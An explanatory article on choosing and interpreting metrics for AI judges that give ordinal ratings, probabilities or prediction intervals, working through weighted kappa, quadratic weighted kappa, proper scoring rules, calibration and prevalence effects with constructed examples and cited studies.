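# Choosing metrics for AI judgments given as ordered categories or ranges

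## Categories, probabilities and ranges: what is being graded

An AI system that rates items is called a *judge*, and is usually a large language model (LLM). It may answer with a step on an ordered scale (such as severity 3 out of 5), with probabilities over the steps, or with a numerical range. To find out how far to trust a judge, an evaluator compares its answers with *reference labels*, which are human ratings of the same items or recorded outcomes. A metric is a formula that summarizes this comparison as a number.

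Most grading of these judgments uses three families of metric. Agreement coefficients measure how closely a judge's categories match the reference. Proper scoring rules grade probabilities and ranges, one answer at a time. Calibration measures check whether things the judge rates as 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The choice of family can reverse the ranking of two judges, so it helps to establish first whether a judge has given categories, probabilities or ranges.

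### Four forms of answer

The simplest answer is a single category. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) had language models score 24,728 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, giving each a whole number from 1 to 6. Harm ratings take the same form. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) asked three LLMs to rate risky language in chatbot replies to patients on a scale from 0 to 5. To anchor the scale, it gave "stop your insulin" as an example of a 5 and a suggestion to try a saline rinse as an example of a 1.

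A model can also spread probability over the whole scale. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the proliferative stage). *Conformal Risk Control for Ordinal Classification* (2024) uses a set of more than 35,000 retinal images graded this way. The grading model in *Look at What Matters* (2026) measures how strongly an image shows each of fourteen lesion patterns and combines these measurements into a weighted severity score. It uses the score to compute cumulative probabilities (the chance that the grade falls on one side of each cut-off), and from those a probability for each grade. An answer might be 0.05, 0.15, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.05 for grades 0 to 4.

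LLM judges have probabilities of this kind too, though most users never look at them. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that a model scoring a text from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each possible score before it prints one, and that printing only the most likely score discards the rest. For example, suppose a judge gives one reply a 0.6 chance of a 7 and a 0.4 chance of an 8, and another reply a 0.6 chance of a 7 and a 0.4 chance of a 3. It prints 7 for both, although the averages are 7.4 and 5.4. If the judge reasons in writing before it scores, the final probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to write, so *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) describes running the judge many times instead and counting how often each score comes up.

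When a question asks for a quantity, the natural answer is a range. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asks models for a *prediction interval*, a lower and an upper bound that should contain the true value with a stated probability, normally 90%. One question asks for the annual silver supply deficit in 2025, in millions of ounces. A model might answer "90 to 150, at 90% confidence", a range that contains the recorded figure of 117.6.

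The most detailed of the four forms is a set of quantiles. A quantile is a value that the quantity should fall below with a given probability. Seven quantiles, at 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 95%, give a median and ranges at 50%, 80% and 90%. In another constructed example, the answer to the silver question might be 90, 95, 105, 115, 127, 140 and 150. The median is then 115, the 50% range is 105 to 127, the 80% range is 95 to 140, and the 90% range is 90 to 150.

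An evaluator can convert a more detailed form of judgment into a simpler one, such as quantiles into a range or probabilities into the most likely grade, but can't recover the detailed form from the simpler one. This is why Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, want researchers to name the judgment scale before they name the metric. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) notes that medical studies use different metrics to measure how well judges match humans, depending on the task, the output format and the rating scale.

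### Ratings and outcomes as references

Essay scores, harm ratings and retinal grades all rest on human raters, and raters disagree. Suppose five teachers give one essay 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, and all five give another essay 3. Both essays average 3, so they get the same reference label even though the teachers disagreed about the first. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) objects to reducing varied ratings to one label in this way, and proposes matching the judge's probabilities to the spread of human ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) treats the step from many ratings to one label as a function that the evaluator chooses, so two evaluators with identical ratings can produce different references.

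Raters can also be wrong. A retina's condition doesn't depend on what the clinician writes down, and the clinician may misread the image. It is less obvious that an essay has a correct score. Rao and Callison-Burch admit that their advice on metrics assumes reliable human labels, and that this assumption is shaky for the subjective, open-ended tasks where people use LLM judges most.

Forecasts are graded against a different kind of reference, an outcome that nobody knew when the judge answered. Qin and Andriushchenko used questions that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, and tested only models whose documented knowledge ended before September 2025. Such a reference does not depend on a rater's taste, but somebody still has to look it up. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) test an AI forecasting system on questions about future events. They use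 Codex, an AI coding agent, to find each result on the web and score the forecast against it.

How to interpret a miss depends on whether the judgment is compared with a human rating or an actual outcome. When an AI judge disagrees with a human rating, either the judge or the rater may be wrong. An outcome outside a 90% range may not indicate any error, because a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges should miss about one time in ten.

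### Agreement, scoring and calibration on a single image

Take one retinal image with reference grade 2, and two judges that answer with probabilities. The numbers are a constructed illustration.

| | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Judge B | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

*Agreement* measures whether the judge's category matches the reference category. Both judges put most probability on grade 2, which matches the reference, so they tie on this measure.

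*Scoring* grades the probabilities themselves. For simplicity, this example uses only the probability that the grade is 2 or worse. Judge A gives 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.80 and judge B gives 0.96 + 0.02 = 0.98. The grade was 2 or worse, so a perfect forecast would be 1. The squared errors are (1 − 0.80)² = 0.04 for A and (1 − 0.98)² = 0.0004 for B. Lower is better, so B scores much better.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so measuring it takes many images. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, count a forecasting method as calibrated if events to which it assigns probability *p* occur with relative frequency *p*. An evaluator could collect 100 images to which judge A gave a 0.80 chance of being grade 2 or worse, and check whether about 80 of them were. If 80 were, but only 85 of 100 images to which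 judge B gave a 0.98 chance were, then A is calibrated and B is overconfident, even though B scored better on the image above.

A scoring rule gives a value for each item, while accuracy, calibration error and weighted kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with larger penalties for categories further apart) can be computed only for sets of items. Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, uses the per-item values to sort a whole test set from the worst prediction to the best.

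A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. Galdran's example is a disease that affects 60% of a population and a model that returns 0.6 for every patient. The model is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one patient from another. It lacks *sharpness*, which is how narrow or concentrated a forecast is, whether or not it turns out right. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts only. An evaluator can therefore measure sharpness before the outcome is known. A silver forecast of 117 to 118 is very sharp and one of 20 to 400 is not, whatever the deficit turned out to be. Gneiting and colleagues recommend preferring the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

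A scoring rule must also give the judge a reason to report its actual beliefs. The rule is *proper* if doing so gives the best expected score. If lower scores are better and the judge believes the outcome *Y* follows the distribution *G*, this means that E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] for every other forecast *F*.

Some scoring rules that look sensible reward a judge for misreporting its beliefs. Suppose a judge believes that a reply is harmful with probability 0.7, and reports some number *r*. Under squared error, its expected penalty is 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r². That comes to 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.5, and 0.30 if it reports 1, and the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. If the penalty is instead the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, its expected value is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, or 0.7 − 0.4r. This falls as *r* rises, from 0.42 for the honest report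 to 0.30 for a report of 1, so training or selecting judges on this rule would favor exaggeration.

Many scoring rules are proper, however, and the ranking of competing forecasters will generally depend on which one the evaluator chooses, according to *The theory of proper scoring rules* in the documentation of the scoringrules software package.

### Order without equal steps

Most of the scales above are *ordinal*: the categories have an order, but nothing guarantees that the steps between them are equal. The term comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the hardness of minerals as a classic case, and contrasted it with temperature in Centigrade or Fahrenheit, where equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing. He called the temperature kind an *interval scale*. (The word is unlucky here, because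 an interval scale has nothing to do with a prediction interval.)

The distinction matters when anyone takes an average. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians label the potential harm of bad medical advice as None, Mild, Moderate, Severe or Death. Suppose these are numbered 0 to 4 and two hypothetical models each give three pieces of advice. Model P gets None, None and Death, an average of 4/3, or about 1.33. Model Q gets Moderate three times, an average of 2, so Q looks worse. But the 4 for Death was arbitrary. If it were 10, the categories would keep their order, but P's average would rise to 10/3, about 3.33, and P would look worse. The medians, None for P and Moderate for Q, don't change, which is the sort of stability Stevens wanted from a statistic on an ordinal scale. I wouldn't call the median safe either, though, because it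 ignores P's one fatal recommendation.

Stevens did not want to ban averages on ordinal scales and granted that they often lead to fruitful results, but he warned that they go wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, go further, objecting to the whole typology as a guide to choosing statistics. They argue that its users have never dealt with the early criticisms and ignore decades of work in data analysis. A workable middle position is to take the average and then check whether the conclusion holds under a different spacing of the categories.

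Researchers who use LLM judges treat ordinal scales in different ways, and not always consistently. One of Kucia and colleagues' prompts tells the model that "the distance between each grade should be considered equal", which treats an ordinal scale as an interval scale. Doshi takes the highest severity across types of risky language instead of adding the severities, because severity is "ordinal, not additive", but then averages each severity over the three judges. Ratings of 1, 1 and 4 would average to 2, a severity that none of the judges gave.

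### The confusion matrix and its margins

When both the judge and the reference use single categories, a *confusion matrix* contains all the information needed to calculate an agreement coefficient. It is a table of counts, here with a row for each reference category and a column for each judge category, as in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026). The matrix here is a constructed example with 100 items.

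| Reference | Judge: low | Judge: medium | Judge: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Medium | 6 | 20 | 4 | 30 |
| High | 1 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 47 | 37 | 16 | 100 |

The matches are on the diagonal, so *exact agreement* is (40 + 20 + 10)/100 = 70%. Of the 30 misses, 8 + 6 + 4 + 9 = 27 are one step off and 2 + 1 = 3 are two steps off. Exact agreement treats all 30 alike, which is the usual reason for switching to a weighted coefficient. The table also shows that the judge rated 10 of the 20 high items too low.

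The totals along the edges are the *marginal distributions*, which show how often each rater uses each category, regardless of which items receive it. The reference totals are 50 low, 30 medium and 20 high, and the judge's are 47, 37 and 16. Similar marginal distributions are not by themselves evidence of agreement. A judge could match the reference totals and be wrong about all 100 items, by calling 30 of the low items medium, the other 20 low items high, and everything else low.

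### What a bucket throws away

Some categories are made by dividing up a numeric scale. Suppose a judge rates risk from 0 to 100 and an evaluator labels everything below 50 "low" and the rest "high". If the judge answers 51, it is marked wrong when the reference is 49, only 2 points away, but right when the reference is 99, 48 points away.

Real cut-offs are often unevenly spaced. For *CAPSafe*, a safety benchmark for AI agents that plan household tasks, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) had two LLMs score each hazard from 1 to 10. They averaged the two scores and divided the result into low, moderate, high and severe, with the categories starting at 1, 4, 7 and 8.5. The two lower categories are 3 points wide and the two upper ones 1.5. A hazard can go from 1.0 to 3.9 and stay low, whereas a move from 6.9 to 8.6 takes it from moderate past high to severe. They say the narrower categories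 follow the distribution of their scores and separate the extreme hazards more finely. That's a reasonable aim, but any metric that counts steps between these labels will treat 1.5 points at the top of the scale like 3 points at the bottom.

Sometimes an ordered scale has to be reduced to two categories because the reference labels have only two. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark of mental-health counselling by chatbots, an LLM rates the severity of harm in a reply from 1 to 5, but the two human experts who checked those ratings answered only "harmful" or "not harmful". The researchers therefore counted every severity of 2 or more as harmful. In that comparison, a judge that rated a reply 2 and a judge that rated it 5 would get identical credit, whichever agreement coefficient was used.

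## How weighted kappa turns disagreements into one number

The judge that sorted 100 items into low, medium and high matched the reference on 70 of them, and some of those matches were luck. A judge that ignored the items and dealt out the same 47 lows, 37 mediums and 16 highs at random would match the reference about 38 times. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced *kappa* in 1960 to discount such matches:

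κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This judge's kappa is (0.70 − 0.378)/(1 − 0.378) = 0.52. Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

This first version of kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious, as exact agreement does. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) lets the evaluator set a separate penalty for each kind of disagreement. The paper's subtitle refers to nominal scales, whose categories have no order, so the method doesn't require the penalty to grow with the distance between categories. On ordinal scales, evaluators usually do make it grow with distance, and problems begin with the choice of how fast.

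### From a table of counts to a ratio

Calculating weighted kappa requires a table of observed counts, a table of the counts expected by chance, and a penalty for each cell. The expected count in a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the number of items. Of the 100 items, the reference rates 50 low and the judge rates 47 low, so the expected count in the low-low cell is 50 × 47/100 = 23.5. Here are the observed counts, with the expected ones in brackets.

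| Reference | Judge: low | Judge: medium | Judge: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 (23.5) | 8 (18.5) | 2 (8.0) |
| Medium | 6 (14.1) | 20 (11.1) | 4 (4.8) |
| High | 1 (9.4) | 9 (7.4) | 10 (3.2) |

Number the categories 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let *i* and *j* be the numbers that the two raters give. Unweighted kappa has a penalty of 0 when *i* = *j* and 1 otherwise. Linear weights use |*i* − *j*| and quadratic weights use (*i* − *j*)², so a two-step miss costs 1, 2 or 4. Then

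weighted κ = 1 − (sum of penalty × observed count) / (sum of penalty × expected count)

The judge made 27 one-step misses and 3 two-step misses. Chance would produce 44.8 and 17.4.

| Weights | Observed penalty | Expected penalty | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 27 + 3 = 30 | 44.8 + 17.4 = 62.2 | 0.52 |
| Linear | 27 + 2 × 3 = 33 | 44.8 + 2 × 17.4 = 79.6 | 0.59 |
| Quadratic | 27 + 4 × 3 = 39 | 44.8 + 4 × 17.4 = 114.4 | 0.66 |

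Published formulas differ less than they appear to. *TripleGrader* (2026), a web platform on which several people grade the same items from 0 to 10, divides each squared difference by 10². Other authors subtract the penalty from 1 and call the result a credit. Multiplying every penalty by the same positive number doesn't change the ratio, so all of these give the same kappa. If both raters give the same single grade to every item, the expected penalty is zero and kappa is undefined, and *TripleGrader* reports it as not available.

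The rise from 0.52 to 0.66 is typical. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) reports values of 0.61, 0.68 and 0.77 for the three coefficients when two observers rated the same teacher on 35 points of classroom practice, and notes that the same order appears in many real data sets. This order appears when disagreements fall closer to the diagonal than expected by chance, and it can reverse.

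### Two judges that trade places

Suppose people have labeled ten items on a scale from 1 to 5, and two judges rate the same items. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge A | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Judge B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

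Judge A gets eight of ten items right but rates a 1 as a 5 and a 5 as a 1. Judge B gets two right and is one category off on the other eight.

The people and both judges use each category exactly twice, so for either judge, chance would put 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4 items in each of the 25 cells. Of the 20 cells off the diagonal, 8 have ratings that differ by one step, 6 by two, 4 by three and 2 by four. The expected penalty is therefore 0.4 × 20 = 8 without weights, 0.4 × (8 + 12 + 12 + 8) = 16 with linear weights, and 0.4 × (8 + 24 + 36 + 32) = 40 with quadratic weights.

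| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 80% | 20% |
| Unweighted kappa | 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 | 1 − 8/8 = 0 |
| Linear kappa | 1 − 8/16 = 0.5 | 1 − 8/16 = 0.5 |
| Quadratic kappa | 1 − 32/40 = 0.2 | 1 − 8/40 = 0.8 |

Which judge scores higher depends only on the weights. Let *c* be the penalty for a four-step miss when the penalty for a one-step miss is 1. Judge A's total penalty is 2*c* and judge B's is 8. Both are divided by the same denominator, so A has the higher kappa when *c* is below 4 and B does when it is above 4. Unweighted kappa sets *c* at 1, linear kappa at 4, where the judges tie, and quadratic kappa at 16. To choose between the judges, an evaluator has to decide how many one-step misses are as bad as one four-step miss.

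If these were harm ratings, A would have rated one of the two worst items harmless, and most people would prefer B. If an evaluator wanted to use the ratings as labels and could check the extreme ones by hand, A would be the better choice, since eight of its ten labels need no correction. B's unweighted score of 0 can also mislead, because it shows only that B picks the exact category no more often than chance. B's ratings still follow the human ones closely across the whole scale.

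### Quadratic weights as means, variances and a covariance

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) has a second formula that needs no tables. Let *x* be the reference ratings and *y* the judge's, and compute every mean, variance and covariance by dividing by the number of items. The average observed penalty is the average of (*x* − *y*)², which expands to

var *x* + var *y* − 2 cov(*x*, *y*) + (mean *x* − mean *y*)²

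The expected table keeps each rater's marginal distribution and breaks any connection between the two raters. The means and variances therefore stay as they were and the covariance becomes zero, so the average expected penalty is the same expression without the covariance term. Subtracting the ratio from 1 leaves

QWK = 2 cov(*x*, *y*) / (var *x* + var *y* + (mean *x* − mean *y*)²)

In the ten-item example every mean is 3 and every variance is 2. The covariance with the human labels is 0.4 for judge A and 1.6 for judge B, which gives 0.8/4 = 0.2 and 3.2/4 = 0.8, as before. (The version in de Raadt and colleagues multiplies the squared difference in means by *n*/(*n* − 1), because they divide variances and covariances by *n* − 1. The result is identical.)

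Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, derived an equivalent formula after Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, had used QWK to rank entries in contests on scoring essays and grading diabetic retinopathy. They complained that contestants were optimizing a metric whose properties few people understood, and blamed the cumbersome standard definition. Their formula makes it clear that the numerator of the original ratio is a sum of squared errors, so QWK is squared error rescaled by the squared error that two unrelated raters would produce if they gave each rating as often as the real raters do.

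The formula also makes it easy to compare QWK with correlation. Pearson's correlation is cov(*x*, *y*) divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and it ignores differences between the raters' averages or spreads. One version of the *intraclass correlation*, 2 cov(*x*, *y*)/(var *x* + var *y*), falls when the spreads differ, and QWK also falls when the averages differ. For the two classroom observers, Pearson's correlation is 0.83, the intraclass correlation is 0.81 and QWK is 0.77. Those observers disagreed on 23% of the points, always by one step and always with the first observer higher, so their averages differ, which is why QWK is lower than the intraclass correlation.

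Joseph Fleiss and Cohen linked QWK to the intraclass correlation in 1973, and this link is the main theoretical argument for squaring the distance. Broadly, an intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from the raters. Some versions treat a difference between the raters' averages as disagreement, and QWK approaches these as the number of items grows. An evaluator can therefore read QWK as a proportion of variance, which other weights don't generally allow.

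Choosing a scoring model by its QWK can favor one with larger squared errors. Vaughn and Justice proved that, for a linear model whose predictions can be any number, the predictions that maximize QWK are the least-squares predictions spread out from their mean until their variance matches that of the labels. Suppose the labels have variance 2 and the least-squares predictions correlate with them at 0.6. Those predictions have a variance of 0.72, a mean squared error of 1.28 and a QWK of 0.53. Dividing each prediction's distance from the mean by 0.6 raises QWK to 0.60 but also raises the mean squared error to 1.60.

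### The assumption of equal steps

Both |*i* − *j*| and (*i* − *j*)² treat the category numbers as quantities, so mistaking a 1 for a 2 gets the same penalty as mistaking a 4 for a 5. An ordinal scale does not justify assuming that these errors are equally serious. Vaughn and Justice mention this objection, using essay grades as their example, and then set it aside.

*Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, by Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, has a small example that shows how much the spacing between categories matters. One rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 2, 1 and 3. QWK is 0.50. If the top category is renamed 4, the scores become 1, 2, 4 and 2, 1, 4, and QWK rises to 0.78, even though the judgments and the order of the categories are the same. QWK rises because the raters' errors are as large as before, but the wider spread of scores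 increases the penalty expected from chance. Unweighted kappa is 0 in both cases.

Test designers do something close to this renaming of categories when they combine two people's marks for each essay. Doewes and colleagues trained models on a public set of student essays, combining the two marks by taking the higher one, the mean or the sum. The results below are for one essay prompt and their best-performing type of model.

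| Label for training and testing | Quadratic | Linear | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher mark | 0.682 | 0.596 | 0.519 |
| Mean mark | 0.675 | 0.589 | 0.515 |
| Sum of marks | 0.702 | 0.543 | 0.324 |

The same two people marked the same essays in every case, but summed marks run over more steps, so exact matches are rarer and each miss is smaller relative to the overall spread. As a result, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) rises and unweighted kappa falls sharply. A common rule in essay scoring accepts an automated system only if its QWK with human marks is at least 0.70 after rounding. Here the system passes with summed marks and fails with the other two.

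### Seven ratings, two verbal bands

People often translate kappa into words. The usual dictionary comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Verbal label | Lowest kappa that earns it |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0.81 |
| Substantial | 0.61 |
| Moderate | 0.41 |
| Fair | 0.21 |
| Slight | 0 |
| Poor | any negative value |

The choice of kappa can change how strong agreement appears. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, from 1 (currently deployable) to 4 (speculative). A second rater, who had not seen these ratings, scored seven of the mechanisms, drawn at random. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Unweighted kappa is 0.53, linear kappa is 0.63, and quadratic kappa is 0.74, the figure given in the paper's abstract. The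 same seven pairs of ratings therefore show "moderate" agreement without weights and "substantial" agreement with linear or quadratic weights.

The extra 0.21 comes entirely from a larger expected penalty. Ansari gave five 1s, one 2 and one 3, and the second rater gave three 1s, three 2s and one 3. Both disagreements are a single step, so the observed penalty is 2 under all three schemes. The expected penalty is 30/7 without weights, 38/7 with linear weights and 54/7 with quadratic weights, because ratings paired at random would sometimes be two steps apart. Kappa is then 1 − 14/30, 1 − 14/38 and 1 − 14/54. The two raters were never two steps apart, but only one of the seven mechanisms got a 3 from either of them.

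The instructions to the second rater specified quadratic weights before anyone compared ratings, so the weights could not have been chosen afterwards to give a flattering coefficient. But Ansari acknowledges that whether agreement is "moderate" or "substantial" depends on that choice of weights and isn't a robust property of the data. Ansari also reports that agreement on one more mechanism would have raised QWK to 0.87, which is "almost perfect", and recommends the plain count (five exact, two one step apart) as the more transparent summary. A standard error would help little with so few items. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, by Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, corrected the early formulas, which tended to overstate the uncertainty, but the corrected formulas are for large samples.

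Landis and Koch called their bands for kappa "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted patient records into certain, probable, possible and doubtful multiple sclerosis. Even in that example, the label depends on the weights. The counts they print for the 149 Winnipeg patients give an unweighted kappa of 0.21 ("fair"), a linear kappa of 0.38 (also "fair") and a quadratic kappa of 0.52 ("moderate"). Their own analysis deliberately used several sets of weights. One set counted only exact matches as agreement, another also accepted "certain" against "probable", and the loosest accepted any neighboring pair, which raises kappa for those patients to about 0.60. The change in kappa from one set to another shows where the neurologists disagreed.

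The bands are no use for the ten-item example, because judge A is "substantial" without weights and "slight" with quadratic ones, and judge B is the reverse. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* sensibly argues that how much agreement is good enough depends on what people will use the assessment for, so a table of labels can't determine it.

### Exact accuracy and QWK on real judges

Judges A and B are extreme by design, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives enough figures to check whether the choice of metric also matters for real judges. The paper compares three low-cost LLM judges with Jev and the Decider, two models that return probabilities over the permitted answers and write no text. Jev and the Decider each ran in a Choice version, which takes the most probable answer, and a Score version, which rounds the average to the nearest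 level. For seven sets of items that people had rated on ordinal scales, the paper reports each judge's exact accuracy and its *mean QWK*, the average of the QWKs calculated separately for each rubric criterion.

The two measures often order the judges differently. The clearest case is FED-Turn, a set of 75 chatbot replies.

| Judge | Exact | Within one step | Mean absolute error | Mean QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
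| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.6% | 94.1% | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.5% | 92.7% | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 57.7% | 94.7% | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Jev Choice | 56.2% | 90.5% | 0.53 | 0.42 |

Jev Choice ranks last of the four on exact accuracy but first on QWK. Unlike judge B, whose misses are frequent but small, Jev Choice also has the most misses of more than one step and the largest average error, as the middle columns show. Its QWK lead therefore more likely comes from the denominator, which grows when a judge's ratings are more spread out or further from the human average, or from how averaging over criteria weights a few of them. None of the accuracy gaps between Jev Choice and the LLM judges on this set is statistically significant, and a QWK lead of 0.03 on 75 replies is weak evidence too, so neither ranking is a good reason to buy one judge over another.

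Counting both versions of Jev and the Decider, the top judge also differs between accuracy and QWK on other sets. On whole chatbot dialogues, Gemini has the best exact accuracy (56.9%), but Jev Score has the best QWK (0.40, against Gemini's 0.35). On long answers to readers' questions, Decider Score leads Luna on accuracy by 71.7% to 71.6%, but Luna leads on QWK by 0.51 to 0.45. On USR-TC, a set of replies in conversations about set topics, Decider Score leads on accuracy and Gemini on QWK. Luna and Jev Choice have nearly the same accuracy on that set (62.5% and 62.0%), but their QWKs are 0.46 and 0.57.

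When judges differ a lot in quality, the metrics rank them in the same order. On essays by English learners, Decider Score matched the human level 51.0% of the time and had a QWK of 0.42, while Luna matched it 14.1% of the time and had a QWK of 0.13. The choice of metric matters most when judges are similar in quality, which is unfortunately also when people need a metric to choose between them.

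Exact accuracy alone is a poor guide when labels are as skewed as those in HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies. A predictor that gave every reply the same rating matched the label 60.0% of the time, more often than any of the LLM judges or either version of Jev. QWK avoids this problem because constant ratings have no covariance with the labels, so the predictor scores 0.

### For and against the squared penalty

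Ansari defends quadratic weights because a disagreement between neighboring ratings on an ordered scale is less serious than one between distant ratings. This is a good argument for a penalty that increases with distance, but linear weights also do that, so choosing quadratic weights over linear ones needs a separate justification.

According to *Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves (2020)*, the main reasons for either choice are theoretical. Quadratic weights are justified by their connection to the intraclass correlation, while linear kappa can be interpreted as a weighted average of the kappas at each cut-off. In the 100-item table, merging medium with high gives a two-by-two table for "low or not", with a kappa of 0.66. Merging low with medium instead gives a kappa of 0.46 for "high or not". The average of these two kappas, weighted by the disagreement expected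 by chance at each cut-off (0.50 and 0.296), is 0.59, which is the linear kappa for the full table. An evaluator who will eventually choose a cut-off, but doesn't yet know which, has a fair reason to prefer linear weights. The same paper warns that either set of weights can behave badly on some data.

The practical argument for quadratic weights is that they are the convention, which is a better reason than it sounds. De Raadt and colleagues recount the complaint that studies using different weights are generally not comparable, and a shared default would address this. It also gives researchers less room to choose weights that produce a flattering coefficient. In the data that de Raadt and colleagues examined, QWK led to much the same conclusions about reliability as ordinary correlation coefficients did, so readers who know correlations have some sense of what its values mean. They also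 report that some methodologists want to avoid weighted kappa altogether because non-arbitrary weights are so hard to find.

A more serious objection is that squared penalties don't reflect how serious the errors are in a given task. One four-step error counts as much as sixteen one-step errors on every task, from essay marks to harm ratings. Squaring also penalizes errors equally in both directions, so rating a lethal reply harmless counts the same as rating a harmless reply lethal. Cohen's method doesn't require penalties to be squared or symmetric. As *Functional Correlations in the Pursuit of Performance Assessment of Classifiers (2019)* points out, the penalties can be chosen to suit the problem, although a single number loses information whatever they are.

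Custom weights also cause problems. Italy's research evaluation agency compared two ways of sorting journal articles into four merit classes, peer review and a method based on citation data. *Do they agree? (2015)* reports that overall kappa was 0.32 with linear weights and 0.38 with weights the agency devised. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review (2018)* calls the selection of weights "completely subjective" and notes that a different set can change the level of agreement. Conventional weights are therefore more attractive when the people choosing the weights have a stake in the result.

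Quadratic kappa is a reasonable default for describing agreement but a weak basis for choosing between two judges. To choose, an evaluator can calculate the relative weight of large and small errors at which the ranking flips, such as the factor of 4 for judges A and B, and ask the people affected by the errors whether they would set it higher or lower.

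## How the mix of labels moves chance-corrected agreement

Kappa compares a judge's disagreements with the number expected from chance, which depends on how common each label is. A judge can therefore get a very different kappa on a different mix of items, even if it works the same way. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports an extreme case from tests of 21 LLM judges. In RewardBench, one of the benchmarks used, a judge has to pick the better reply in each of 2,981 pairs. The standard loading script always puts the better reply first, so the right answer is always "A", and with this script every judge had a kappa of 0. After the researchers shuffled the order within each pair, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

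The zeros follow from the formula. Suppose the reference label is "A" for all 100 pairs and a judge answers "A" on 95 of them. The judge is right on 95 pairs, but assigning its answers to the pairs at random would also produce 95 matches. Observed and expected agreement are equal, so kappa is 0 however good the judge is. The zero is fair in one respect, because the unshuffled pairs can't show whether a judge can tell a good reply from a bad one. A judge could get every pair right by always answering "A" without reading the replies.

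### High agreement with low kappa

Most test sets are less extreme, but kappa can still be low when raters agree on nearly every item and one label is far more common than the rest. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this problem in 1990, and statisticians often call it the *prevalence paradox*. In their 2023 critique of QWK, Doewes and colleagues illustrate it with two raters who sort 200 items into two categories and disagree on 20 of them.

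| | Both say yes | Both say no | Disagree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 90 | 90 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Skewed set | 170 | 10 | 20 | 0.44 |

Agreement is 90% in both sets. In the balanced set, expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. In the skewed set, both raters say yes 90% of the time, so expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.44.

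The statistician Kilem Gwet attributes the effect of the label mix on kappa to the way kappa defines chance. *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) summarizes his objection that kappa's chance term uses every rating, as if the raters had assigned all of them at random, a premise he finds unacceptable. The paper also reports a 2002 reply by Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is hard to achieve on any measure when the items are nearly all alike.

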